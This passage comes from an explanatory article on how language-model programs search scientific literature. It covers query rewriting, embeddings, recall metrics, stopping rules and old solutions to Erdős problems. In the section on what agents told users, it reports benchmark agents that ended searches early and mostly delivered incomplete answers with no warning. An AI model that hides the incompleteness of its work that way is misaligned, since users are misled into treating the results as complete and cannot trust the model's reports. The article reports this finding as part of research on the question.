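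Finally, the program looks for relevant papers whose meaning is farthest from the original question, and the model uses them to write new queries. If a paper on workplace parking charges has passed the grading, for example, its vocabulary could lead to other studies of parking policy that measured cycling without mentioning it in their titles. The program repeats the chasing and querying until it has enough highly relevant papers or reaches its limit on the number of candidates graded. The institute's announcement of an earlier version, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Introduces Ai2 Paper Finder* (2025), compares this to how people pick up new vocabulary from their first results and search again.

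*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from repeated searching. On 1,111 computer science questions, a single search combining keywords and embeddings put 21% of the relevant papers in its first 100 results. The best program that searched repeatedly put 31% in its first 100 and found 35% in total. *ScholarQuest* also tested several language models with the same search tools on 100 questions whose answers had been checked more carefully. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 65% of the relevant papers. It made about 64 tool calls per question, retrieved about 1,100 candidates, and wrote queries averaging three words. Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many calls, wrote longer queries, and found 42%.

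Questions that excluded something were much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found only 41% of the papers for these questions, compared with 82% for questions that named a dataset or an experimental setting. One question asked for work on remote replication but not local replication. All three complete search programs searched for the excluded term and found none of the eight correct papers. Repeated searching can make such a mistake worse, because the program then follows citations from the wrong papers.

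### How embeddings match different words

A keyword search uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, like the index at the back of a book. Tay (2025), in *The Case of the Vanishing Hit Count*, explains that the program only has to find the overlap between the lists for "cycling" and "commuting" to report that exactly 205 documents contain both. A paper that uses only the term "modal shift" is on neither list, so the search misses it.

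Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead. A model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and has learned to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. The program does the same to the query and usually measures how close it is to a document by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If q is the query's vector and d is the document's,

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

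Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The question about walking and cycling has the vector (3, 4), and a paper on modal shift has (4, 3). Their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, even if they have no important words in common. A paper on the metal in bicycle frames has (4, −3), so its similarity to the question is 0, although it mentions cycling throughout. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them stand for.

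Every document has some similarity to the query, so the list of matches has no natural end. The program returns a fixed number of the closest documents, which is why some tools always show exactly 100 results. Comparing the query with every vector in a large database is slow, so many programs use a shortcut that occasionally misses some of the closest documents.

Embeddings make differences in vocabulary much less of a problem, but they still rank papers by similarity, and a useful paper from another field may not be similar. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 research problems from 26 fields and paired each with a paper on a different topic whose idea had helped solve it. For example, they paired a problem from the paper that introduced diffusion models, a method for generating images and other data, with a paper on statistical physics. They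 then mixed each useful paper with 150 others that looked relevant but weren't useful.

The best of 11 retrieval methods put the useful paper in its top ten 26% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on scientific papers, did so 9% of the time, and a language model that read the candidates did so 81% of the time. A pipeline's grading step may therefore be able to recognize a useful paper from another field that its retrieval step would probably never pass to it.

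The best way of rewriting the query was to have a language model write an imaginary document that would answer the question, then look for real papers with similar words. This raised the success rate of keyword search from 16% to 44%. Retraining embedding models on examples of borrowed ideas raised the best result to 70%. A real search would probably be harder for all of these methods, because the useful paper would have to be picked out of millions rather than 151.

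Science-trained models such as SPECTER2 probably got poor results because they learn from citations. Training moves a paper's embedding closer to those of the papers it cites and further from others. Two literatures that don't cite each other, like the fish oil and Raynaud's papers that Swanson connected, would therefore tend to end up far apart.

Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, found the same weakness when looking for papers that solve one mathematical problem under different names. Control engineers say "Kalman filter", researchers who study drug doses say "Bayesian forecasting", and geoscientists say "data assimilation" for essentially the same calculation. Kulikowski had a language model describe the calculation in each of 109 papers without the field's vocabulary or the method's name. Plain word matching on these descriptions scored 0.513, on a scale where 1 means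 that every true match ranks above every false one. On the original abstracts it scored 0.222, and four science-trained embedding models scored between 0.095 and 0.182. However, a language model has to describe every paper this way before anyone searches, and the method only looks for shared calculations.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions in an embedding also limits which sets of documents any query can return. Suppose three papers sit at points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a search returns the two nearest to the query. It can return papers 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3, wherever the query falls. Placing the papers at the corners of a triangle solves this, but larger collections need more dimensions. The paper includes a test made of very simple queries to expose this limit, and leading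 embedding models failed it.

In a comparison of four AI search tools for The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, Zhou and Bishtawi found that keyword search was still better for exact phrases, chemical formulas and papers the user already knew about.

### Scoring a search against authors' reference lists

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested a similar pipeline on 250 computer science papers from June 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote ten queries, which the program sent to three scholarly databases. The program then followed references backwards for up to three steps and ranked everything it had found. The researchers treated the paper's own reference list as the correct answer, counting only references on arXiv, an average of about 37 per paper.

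Searching the databases without following references found only about 15% of the cited papers, even when it returned around 100,000 results. Following references raised this to over 80%, but the list had to be very long:

| Papers in the ranked list | Recall, best ranking method | Cited papers found, of about 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 3 or 4 |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 19 |
| 10,000 | Over 80% | About 30 |

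At 30 seconds per abstract, a person would need 83 hours to screen 10,000 papers, so a pool that size is useful mainly if a language model can grade it. The ranking methods Sahu and colleagues tried still left nearly half of the cited papers outside the top 1,000.

The 80% may also be higher than a researcher could expect, because the program started from a finished paper, whereas someone starting a project has only a question. The instructions for one ranking method also told the model to give a score of 0 to any duplicate of the paper being tested, so that paper could evidently turn up in the pool. If it did so before the program began following references, the program would have copied the correct answers from that paper's reference list. Sahu and colleagues don't describe a step that prevents this.

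### Whether a reference list is the right answer

Sahu and colleagues doubted that reference lists were a good standard, so they had another language model grade the cited papers and equally long lists from the automated rankings. The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 for how closely its title and abstract matched the citing paper's topic. It gave at least a 3, which the researchers describe as moderately relevant, to 51% of the human citations and 86–88% of the papers in the best two automated lists.

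Much of that gap arises because authors also cite work for reasons other than its relevance to their topic. The citations with low grades included Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and PyTorch, the software many researchers run it on. Authors should credit such work, although it is unrelated to their paper's topic. Most of the human citations that fell short got a 2, meaning they touched on the topic as a secondary matter.

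Authors also cited themselves or their co-authors more often. Papers that share an author with the citing paper made up 5.1% of human citations, 2.5 times their share of the best automated lists (about 2%). Including papers by anyone who had published with one of the authors raises the shares to 12.2% and about 7%. Favoring familiar people explains little of the gap in relevance, however, because the difference in self-citation is only 3 percentage points and self-citations got slightly higher grades than the authors' other citations.

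The comparison was also biased toward the automated lists. The best two used embeddings, at least in part, to choose papers whose abstracts resembled the paper being tested, and the judge then graded those abstracts for resemblance. A third list, from a language model that argued for and against citing each paper, averaged 46 out of 100, below the human citations' average of 51.

Language models also have known faults as judges. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that they consistently gave inflated grades to passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and surface wording could sway them. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they tend to accept irrelevant passages that contain the query's words. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested such judges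 on Brazilian Portuguese documents, found them adequate for comparing search systems on some measures, but not on the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Sahu and colleagues also compared shares of relevant documents, though over longer lists, and used a single judge without checking its judgments against people's.

Other evidence is more favorable. When Pan and colleagues had three experts regrade 450 results, the experts agreed exactly with the models' three-level grades 84% of the time. They found that only one of the 150 papers the models graded as irrelevant fully met the request. But the experts, like the models, saw only titles, abstracts and other basic details, so the comparison doesn't test whether an abstract is enough to judge a paper.

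So the 51% is weak evidence that authors cite badly, but it does show a problem with using their reference lists to measure recall. The researcher in the first section collected 40 papers, 30 of them relevant, when 200 relevant papers existed. If the researcher cited all 40, a search that found 24 of the 30 relevant papers and none of the 10 irrelevant ones would score 60% against the list. It would get that score whether its true recall was 12%, because it found no other relevant papers, or 97%, because it also found the 170 that the researcher missed.

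A reference list contains only the papers that an author found before they stopped searching and then chose to cite. A program that writes its queries from the author's text will tend to use the author's vocabulary, so it may miss the same papers the author missed. Recall against reference lists is still a reasonable way to compare two programs on the same task, but it can't measure how completely either one covers the literature.

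### Reading every record instead

In another design, a language model reads the title and abstract of every record in a database and classifies each record as relevant or irrelevant. This avoids most of the problems of retrieval because it uses no queries.

In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) compared screening by a language model with a Cochrane search filter, a set of keywords and rules that picks out randomized trials. They took all 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes". Two reviewers screened the records by hand and identified 210 as main reports of randomized trials. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, screened the same records.

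| | Trials found, of 210 | Other records let through | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane filter | 209 | 1,988 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 210 | 870 | 19.4% |

The filter missed one trial because its title and abstract used the abbreviation "RCT" and no word beginning with "random". A difference of one trial is too small to show that the model has better recall. The model's clearer benefit is that people had half as many records to check.

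Tran and colleagues used one keyword to narrow the records even though, as they point out, recognizing a randomized trial is a fairly simple task. PubMed added 179,000 records that month, and the model could have read them all for about $91 at the study's cost of $0.00051 per abstract. But it had wrongly accepted 14% of the diabetes records that weren't trials. The same rate across the whole month's records would have left people with about 25,000 to check. The researchers suggest keeping a keyword for the disease and having the model read everything that matches. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) also starts with deliberately broad keyword searches, then uses the model to remove irrelevant records.

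Models have since done well on harder criteria. In *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash screened 16,645 records from five sets for about $23 and missed four relevant ones. In *Every Record or Rank and Stop* (2026), a model that judged every record across 38 topics found 191 of the 202 relevant ones (94.6%). Single human screeners did worse in Gartlehner and colleagues' experiment and pairs did slightly better, although they screened different reviews. The abstracts of the few records the model missed lacked the deciding term, so a person reading them might have missed those records too.

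The advantage of this design is easiest to see by splitting recall into its parts. Let c be the share of relevant papers that are in the database, r the share of those that reach the model, and g the share of those that the model accepts. Then

recall = c × r × g.

Suppose the database holds 90% of the relevant papers, the queries and citations reach 60% of those, and the model accepts 95% of the relevant papers it reads. Recall is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 51%. If the model instead reads every record in the database, recall rises to about 86%, because it can find papers that use unfamiliar words and that no other paper cites. But if it reads only the results of someone else's keyword search, as screening tools usually do, the share of relevant papers it reaches still depends on that search.

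An automated search also can't find a connection that its instructions don't describe, even if it reads every paper. A model told to accept papers about Raynaud's syndrome would have rejected every fish oil paper that didn't mention the syndrome.

### What no search can reach

Both designs depend on what is in the database, which for many papers is only the title and abstract because publishers keep much of the full text behind paywalls. *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025) describes a system that could search about 100 million abstracts by keyword, but could search passages from only 11.7 million open-access papers.

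*AstaBench* gives some idea of how much access to the full text matters. It reports results for Asta Paper Finder on 199 questions about details in particular papers, such as how much certain genes in mouse neurons increase their contact with other stretches of DNA. The program found about 92% of the papers for the 85 questions whose papers were indexed in full. It found 70% across all 199 questions, which implies only about 54% for the other 114, whose papers were indexed only by abstract. The two groups may differ in other ways, but an abstract often leaves out the detail being sought, and it may also omit a side effect or a method that someone in another field could use. These tools also mostly miss the content of figures unless the text describes it.

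Theses, government reports and articles in small journals often have no record in the large databases. Older papers may be missing too. PubMed, for example, once didn't cover the 1950s reports on hexamethonium. Even papers that are free online can be hard to match to a record. When Sahu and colleagues looked up 22,935 arXiv papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, 13% had no match, though some of those may have been in the index under another identifier. A program can search more databases, but someone has to know that they exist and arrange access. According to Zhou and Bishtawi, users of AI search tools often can't tell whether a paper is missing because the tool doesn't cover it or because the search failed to retrieve it.

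An automated search can't find unpublished results, no matter how many databases it covers. The published 1978 study of hexamethonium left out two volunteers' illnesses, so the only way to learn about them was to ask the people who ran the study.

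## How an automated search decides to stop

Asta Paper Finder keeps searching until it has enough highly relevant papers or has graded a set number of candidates. Neither condition depends on how many relevant papers it has yet to find. Other programs try to estimate that number from how the search has gone so far.

### When new papers stop turning up

The simplest method is to stop after several rounds in a row find nothing new. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) describes an agent that searches two research databases, PubMed and Semantic Scholar, for published advice on who should be eligible for clinical trials. A language model scores each paper's relevance from 1 to 5. High-scoring papers join a queue, and the model uses each in turn to write new queries. The search ends when the queue is empty and five rounds in a row have found no new relevant papers.

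Five empty rounds are stronger evidence that no relevant papers remain if those rounds could easily have found them. Suppose ten relevant papers remain, and each has a 5% chance of turning up in any one round. The chance that five rounds find none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each paper has only a 1% chance per round, this rises to about 61%. Papers that the agent's queries and citations can't reach will never turn up, so the agent will stop no matter how many there are.

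Even a productive search can go a long time without finding anything. One question in *ScholarQuest* asked for papers that use a certain machine-learning method to summarize videos, and had 11 correct answers. Pan and colleagues list what each search program found and when. PaperScout, the best program overall, found nine of the papers in its first four tool calls and the tenth on its sixth. The next 13 calls found no more correct papers, but the twentieth found the last one by following citations from a paper the program already had. A rule that ended the search after ten fruitless calls would have missed it. Another program made 17 fruitless calls in a row before finding its eighth paper, and it never found the other three.

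### Fitting a curve to the discoveries

A program can also use the rate of discovery to estimate how many papers are left. Suppose N∞ relevant papers exist, and each one not yet found is equally likely to turn up next. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the number remaining, and the number found after reading t records is

N(t) = N∞(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. After τ records, the program has found 63% of the papers, and after 3τ it has found 95%.

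Two points on the curve are enough for a rough estimate. If the first 100 records contain 40 relevant papers and the next 100 contain 20, the yield has halved. If it keeps halving, later batches of 100 will contain 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, bringing the overall total to 80. The program has found 60 of them, so its estimated recall is 75%.

Undermind, a commercial literature search tool, makes estimates of this kind. The company's white paper, quoted in Tay's *Undermind.ai* (2024), calls a search "converged" when the program predicts that further reading won't reveal more relevant papers. Users see the estimate as a percentage, and Singapore Management University Libraries advise them to always check it.

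Tay tried Undermind on the topic of a meta-analysis about creativity and dyslexia, which had included nine studies. The tool estimated that it had found 90% of the relevant papers. Even after he extended the search to 280 papers, it had found only six of the nine, though he believed the other three were in the database it was searching. If recall was 90%, the chance of finding six or fewer would be about 5%. But this was a single search with an early version of the tool. On other topics, Tay compared the estimates with published systematic reviews and was amazed at how accurate they were.

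The formula assumes that every missing paper is equally easy to find. In the earlier example, the researcher finds half of the remaining papers in the home field each day and none of the 80 in another field. The daily yields fit the curve perfectly and imply a total of 120, although 200 relevant papers exist. After four days the estimated recall is 94%, but the true recall is 56%.

If the researcher's queries occasionally reached the other field, the curve would flatten a little more slowly than the formula predicts. Finding 2% of that field's remaining papers each day, for example, would add only one or two papers to the daily yield, which the researcher could easily mistake for chance.

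### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for papers. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the first search's papers, so its recall seems to be about 50%. Its 50 papers would then be half of the total, which gives

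N = n₁n₂/m = 60 × 50/30 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. Together the searches have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different papers, so 20 are missing.

The formula is right only if a paper found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Searches with similar wording break that condition, which is also why seeing the same titles again can mislead a researcher. If the two searches had 45 papers in common instead of 30, the formula would give a total of about 67. The searches would have found 65 different papers, so recall would appear to be 97%, although 35 of the 100 papers would be missing.

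Papers in another field may not affect a capture-recapture estimate of how many relevant papers exist. Suppose there are 120 relevant papers in the home field and 80 in another field. Each of two searches finds a random half of the 120 and none of the 80, with 30 papers in common. The formula gives 60 × 60/30 = 120, which is the number in the home field alone. The searches have found 90 different papers, so recall appears to be 90/120, or 75%, but it is actually 90/200, or 45%.

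A search in the other field's vocabulary would find some of the missing papers, but it would also make the estimate too high. If it found 40 papers and only two of them were among the first search's 60, the formula would give an estimate of 1,200 relevant papers, six times the true number. The researcher would at least know that many papers were missing.

Undermind's white paper used this method to check converged searches against Google Scholar. As Tay explains, Undermind had found practically everything relevant that Google Scholar found, which implies a recall close to 100%. But both tools probably do best on papers whose text resembles the question, so the same papers are likely to be hard for both to find.

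Undermind's newer benchmark, *AI built for scientific literature*, reports a lower figure, an average recall of 73% after ten minutes across 23 research goals. General-purpose models searching the web reached between 29% and 39% in the same time. Undermind sells one of the tools compared. The benchmark also counts a run that finished early at its final recall, so the averages can't be used to tell how many of the general-purpose models stopped early and how many were still searching.

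### Sampling the unread records

A random sample of the unread records avoids the problem of similar searches because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. Blair and Maron used samples of unretrieved documents to find out how much the lawyers had missed.

Suppose a program leaves 10,000 records unread, and a reviewer screens 300 of them at random without finding a relevant one. If 1% of the unread records were relevant, the chance of this would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. So the reviewer can't confidently rule out 100 missed papers. If the search has found 150 relevant papers, its recall could be as low as 60%. Ruling out more than ten missed papers with the same confidence would take a sample of about 2,600. At 30 seconds a record, that is almost 22 hours of screening instead of two and a half.

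In 2020, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a formal test for when to stop screening. The reviewer chooses a target, such as 95% recall, and screens a random sample of the remaining records. The reviewer then calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant records if recall were still below the target. If that probability is low enough, for example under 5%, the reviewer can stop.

The test covers only the collection the reviewer sampled. If the 10,000 records came from one keyword search of MEDLINE, the sample gives no information about papers that the keywords missed or that are only in a transport database. Sampling an entire database would solve part of this problem, but relevant papers are usually too rare for that to be practical. Semantic Scholar held roughly 200 million papers when Tay wrote about it. If a search had missed 100 relevant ones, someone reading at random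 would get through about two million records for each one they found.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A reviewer with a specific decision to make may not need to know what the search has missed. Fletcher and Stevenson's Confidence Boundary rule for diagnostic tests uses the estimate's margin of error to decide when to stop. If the threshold for sensitivity is 75%, an estimate of 85% would end the search if the margin were 6 percentage points, but not if it were 12, because the range would then include 75%.

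They also tried a cruder rule, Harmonic Shrinkage, which ignores the margin of error. It stops the search once every estimate so far has been on the same side of the threshold by at least a certain distance, which shrinks as studies accumulate. With their settings, a first study showing a sensitivity of 82% would end the search.

Fletcher and Stevenson compared both with older rules based on recall. One stops when the rate of finding relevant documents falls well below its initial level. Another uses random samples to estimate how many relevant documents exist and chooses a cutoff accordingly. A third draws three relevant documents at random, sets them aside as targets, and then works down the ranked list until it has come across all three. The results for sensitivity were:

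| Stopping rule | Documents left unread | Recall | Same conclusion as with all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rate of discovery | 75% | 91% | 98% |
| Estimated total | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| Three random targets | 49% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 93% | 18% | 81% |
| Confidence Boundary | 74% | 42% | 93% |

On these figures, Confidence Boundary saved no more work than the rule based on a falling rate of discovery, and it led to the wrong conclusion more often. For false positive rates, it saved more work (85% of the documents left unread, compared with 75%) but was slightly less accurate (97%, compared with 99%).

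Confidence Boundary has the advantage of responding to how clear the evidence is. In 22% of the sensitivity cases it never stopped, because the estimate stayed too close to the threshold. In the others it stopped very early, leaving about 95% of the documents unread on average. Fletcher and Stevenson also checked whether each rule stopped when the full evidence was clear enough for a confident decision and kept going when it wasn't. Confidence Boundary did this in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the rule based on a falling rate of discovery, which usually stops whether or not the question has a clear answer.

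### Longer searches by language models

A search agent need not have any formal stopping rule. Within whatever limits the software sets, the model decides when it has done enough.

Pan and colleagues allowed each model up to 15 rounds of five tool calls each, or 75 calls in all. GPT-5.6 Sol used most of these and found far more papers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used fewer than half. Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the models that made more calls tended, if anything, to find slightly fewer papers. Gemini found 42% of the papers, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro found 36% with 61 calls and GLM-5.3 found 28% with 51. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't show that Gemini would have found more by continuing.

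GPT-5.6 Sol also had its own prompt for keyword searches, which may explain part of its lead. Most of that lead came from papers far down its list. Its first 50 results contained 33% of the relevant papers, compared with 30% for Gemini, so a researcher who read only those 50 would have gained little from the longer search.

### Do agents stop before they have read enough?

These comparisons can't separate stopping too early from searching badly. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) came closer by giving agents a folder containing an entire collection and asking them to find every document that met a condition. The agents had no internet access and didn't need it, because they could have opened every file in the folder.

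The ten collections ranged from 4,676 to 290,956 documents and came from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. One task was to find every biomedical article in which a drug reaction included acute kidney injury. Another was to find every passage from a court opinion that cited a particular case, after the researchers had hidden the case's name. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents were correct answers. Each agent did each task ten times, each time on a different random half of the collection.

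GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code. Both are programs that let a model open files and write and run code. Zhang and colleagues scored the results by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is low if either one is low. A search with perfect precision but 10% recall scores only 18%. These are the averages over all the tasks, with a simpler program in the last row for comparison:

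| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens used per token in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | 2.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading every document | 43.5% | 80.8% | 54.5% | 1.61 |

The Codex agents used far fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) than the collections contained, so they can't have read most of the documents. The token counts exclude text that the provider had stored from earlier in the same run.

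To check whether the agents could recognize the right documents, Zhang and colleagues also gave them sets of 100 to judge. All three had an F1 of 93–94%. These scores don't prove that the problem was searching rather than judging, because half of the documents in these sets were correct answers, which makes high precision much easier. Opus found about 47 of the 50 correct documents and wrongly accepted two or three of the others. At the same error rates, if it read every document in a collection of 1,000 with 50 correct ones, it would find 47 and wrongly accept about 49, giving an F1 of 64%.

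The errors may also be fewer than they seem. Another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, reviewed 1,000 documents that the agents had supposedly accepted by mistake and classified 58.5% as correct acceptances that the original datasets had mislabeled.

Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how rare the correct documents are. It was about 93% for all three agents on the small sets. On the large collections it fell to 82% for Opus and to 63% and 70% for the Codex agents. Between searches of a tenth of each collection and searches of the whole, the Codex agents' recall fell from 80% and 84% to 48% and 53%, while Opus's fell only from 84% to 81%.

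### Writing rules instead of reading

The largest collection paired 290,956 statements with short passages, and the task was to find every statement that its passage contradicted. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 pairs and wrote rules to detect contradictions from clues such as negations, numbers and dates. It ran the rules on the whole collection, looked at samples of the matches, and refined the rules over several rounds. It found 18% of the contradictions and never read any identifiable text from 99% of the pairs.

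These rules have the same weakness as keywords. In another task, a claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. GPT-6 Astra had written a rule that compared the words in each claim with the words in the evidence, and the rule discarded this one because both ratings appeared in the claim and in the evidence. A model that read the claim would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Across the benchmark, when most of a correct document's text reached an agent, the agent included the document in its answer 91% of the time. In three tasks, including the one about contradictions, 84–98% of the answers that the Codex agents missed were in documents they had seen no part of.

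Opus divided the 290,956 pairs into 179 batches and gave them to copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. This raised recall to 80%. The copies marked 5,161 pairs as uncertain. Opus looked at 30 of these and then accepted all 5,161, which helped lower precision to 55%.

Reading most of a collection wasn't always enough. In a task to find court decisions that misdescribed an earlier case, the copies of Haiku read most of the text in 81% of the documents, but Opus's recall was only 34%. Haiku may have been worse at this kind of judgment, since Opus itself found 80% of the misdescriptions in the set of 100.

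Zhang and colleagues' simpler program did not let the model decide when to stop. It gave GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, up to 20 documents at a time until Luna had judged them all. Luna's recall of 80.8% almost matched Opus's, with 37% fewer tokens. But its precision was much lower, so someone would have to remove more wrong answers. The program also ran only once on each collection, whereas the agents ran ten times.

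The results most relevant to literature search come from two medical collections. When the task was to find articles reporting particular drug reactions, all three agents and Luna found 74% to 78% of them, so reading everything made little difference. When the task was to find trial comparisons in which the treatment reduced a measured outcome, Opus found 97%, Luna 94%, GPT-6 Astra 86% and GPT-6.1 Sol 78%.

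### What the agents told the user

In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents didn't say in their final message that the results might be incomplete. They did in the other 16, 14 of which were on the collection of contradictions. In one message, the agent called its answer a "best-effort result" and said it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus acknowledged that its results might be incomplete. In another 27, it mentioned only a limitation of its method, such as filtering by keyword.

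Zhang and colleagues describe the Codex agents' silence as misleading. The instructions asked only for the answers, not for an account of the search, and omitting that account isn't the same as claiming to have found everything. But a user who asks for every matching document and receives a list with no warning will probably assume it is complete, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did with less reason to.

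Unlike those lawyers, the agents had a way to notice the problem. Although a researcher can't count the papers that a search failed to retrieve, the agents could count how many of the 145,478 files in their folder they had opened. They could then have continued searching or reported the number. They could also have drawn a random sample of the unread files, judged them, and estimated how many answers their rules were missing.

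### Satisficing or only something like it

Fletcher and Stevenson's Confidence Boundary rule is a clear case of satisficing, because the search stops at the first body of evidence that settles the question. A program that stops when its estimated recall reaches 95% is also satisficing, with the reading list as the option and 95% as the aspiration level. A limit on tool calls is different because it ends the search regardless of what it has found, much as boredom does for a lazy searcher.

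It is harder to say which of these the Codex agents resemble. The user asked them to find every answer, and they stopped well short of that. They may have been working to a lower standard of their own, such as a set of rules that looked accurate on the samples they checked. That would be satisficing in Simon's sense, but they would have been judging precision instead of recall, because checking a sample of matches doesn't measure how many relevant documents the rules missed.

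The agents may instead have stopped because they had worked for about as long as they usually do. On the contradiction task, GPT-6.1 Sol saw most of the text of 4,510 documents when it was given a quarter of the collection, but of only 1,338 when it was given all of it. A searcher holding to a fixed level of recall should have read more as the collection grew. But Simon allowed the aspiration level to fall when a search proves difficult, so the agent may also have read less because it had lowered its standard.

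Researchers could separate these explanations by asking an agent to find half of the relevant documents in one run and 95% in another, keeping the collection and everything else the same. An agent that satisfices should read much more in the second run, while one that works for a habitual length of time should stop at about the same point in both.

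## What automated searches have found that people had missed

A search with mediocre recall can still find something that every specialist overlooked. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where one old paper can settle a question and an expert can check whether the paper settles it.

### Old solutions to "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 on a website that lists each one as open or solved. In practice, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. People have wasted time as a result. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney worked on one of the problems and recommended it to other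 students before discovering that it had been solved long ago in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

In 2025, Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to look for a solution to every open problem on the list. They describe the results in a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies from OpenAI and outside researchers. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search despite the "open" label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems (in one case, to the second of two parts) and notable partial results on ten others. It sometimes exaggerated the partial results, but Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference.

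Their first success was problem #339, which concerns the numbers one can make by adding distinct members of a set. It comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Anyone following those citations would have had to work out which ones dealt with this question. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.

With problem #515, the obstacle was vocabulary. Erdős asked about entire functions, which are smooth functions defined on the whole complex plane. If f is such a function and not a polynomial, is there always a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ? Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman had answered this in 1984, but their paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the center of any circle is no more than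 its average around the circle. The connection is that log|f| is subharmonic whenever f is entire, and

e^(−λ log|f|) = |f|^(−λ).

A mathematician who knows this can see that the 1984 result covers Erdős's question, but a search for the words or formula in the question would probably not find the paper. Sawhney and Sellke also had to check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to go to minus infinity, as log|f| does wherever f is zero, because some definitions don't. GPT-5 pointed them to the passages showing that it does allow this.

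The solution to Problem #1043 was hidden in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. The problem concerns polynomials f with leading coefficient 1, and the set of points z in the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1. For f(z) = z², this set is a disc of radius 1, whose shadow on any straight line has length 2. Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1958 whether there is always some line on which the shadow is no longer than 2. Pommerenke showed that there isn't, because some polynomials have a shadow longer than 2.386 in every direction. His paper solves several of the other 1958 problems more prominently, and even the published review omits this result. Most of the proof is in an earlier paper of his in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

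For problem #750, GPT-5 had to make an easy deduction that a keyword search can't make. Part of the problem asks for graphs in which any m points include nearly half that are unconnected to each other. The paper GPT-5 found proves something slightly different, that nearly all of the m points can be split into two groups with no connections inside either group. The larger group must contain nearly half of the points, which answers the question.

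### A second search of the same list

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its own program, Aletheia, on the 700 problems still marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened. Aletheia could either solve a problem or find an existing solution, and its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and 137 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős evidently hadn't meant. Some of these problems had errors in their wording, but more often a technical term had several valid meanings and nobody had told Aletheia which one Bloom's site uses. That left 13, which the latest version of the paper sorts as follows:

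| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to all or part of the problem | 4 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but people then found an earlier one in print | 4 |
| Existing solution that Aletheia found in print | 5 |

As people searched further, the number of solutions counted as new fell from nine to five in the first public version of the paper, and finally to four. Checking whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took longer than any other step. Feng and colleagues think people quite likely found the remaining solutions years ago too, but didn't consider them worth publishing.

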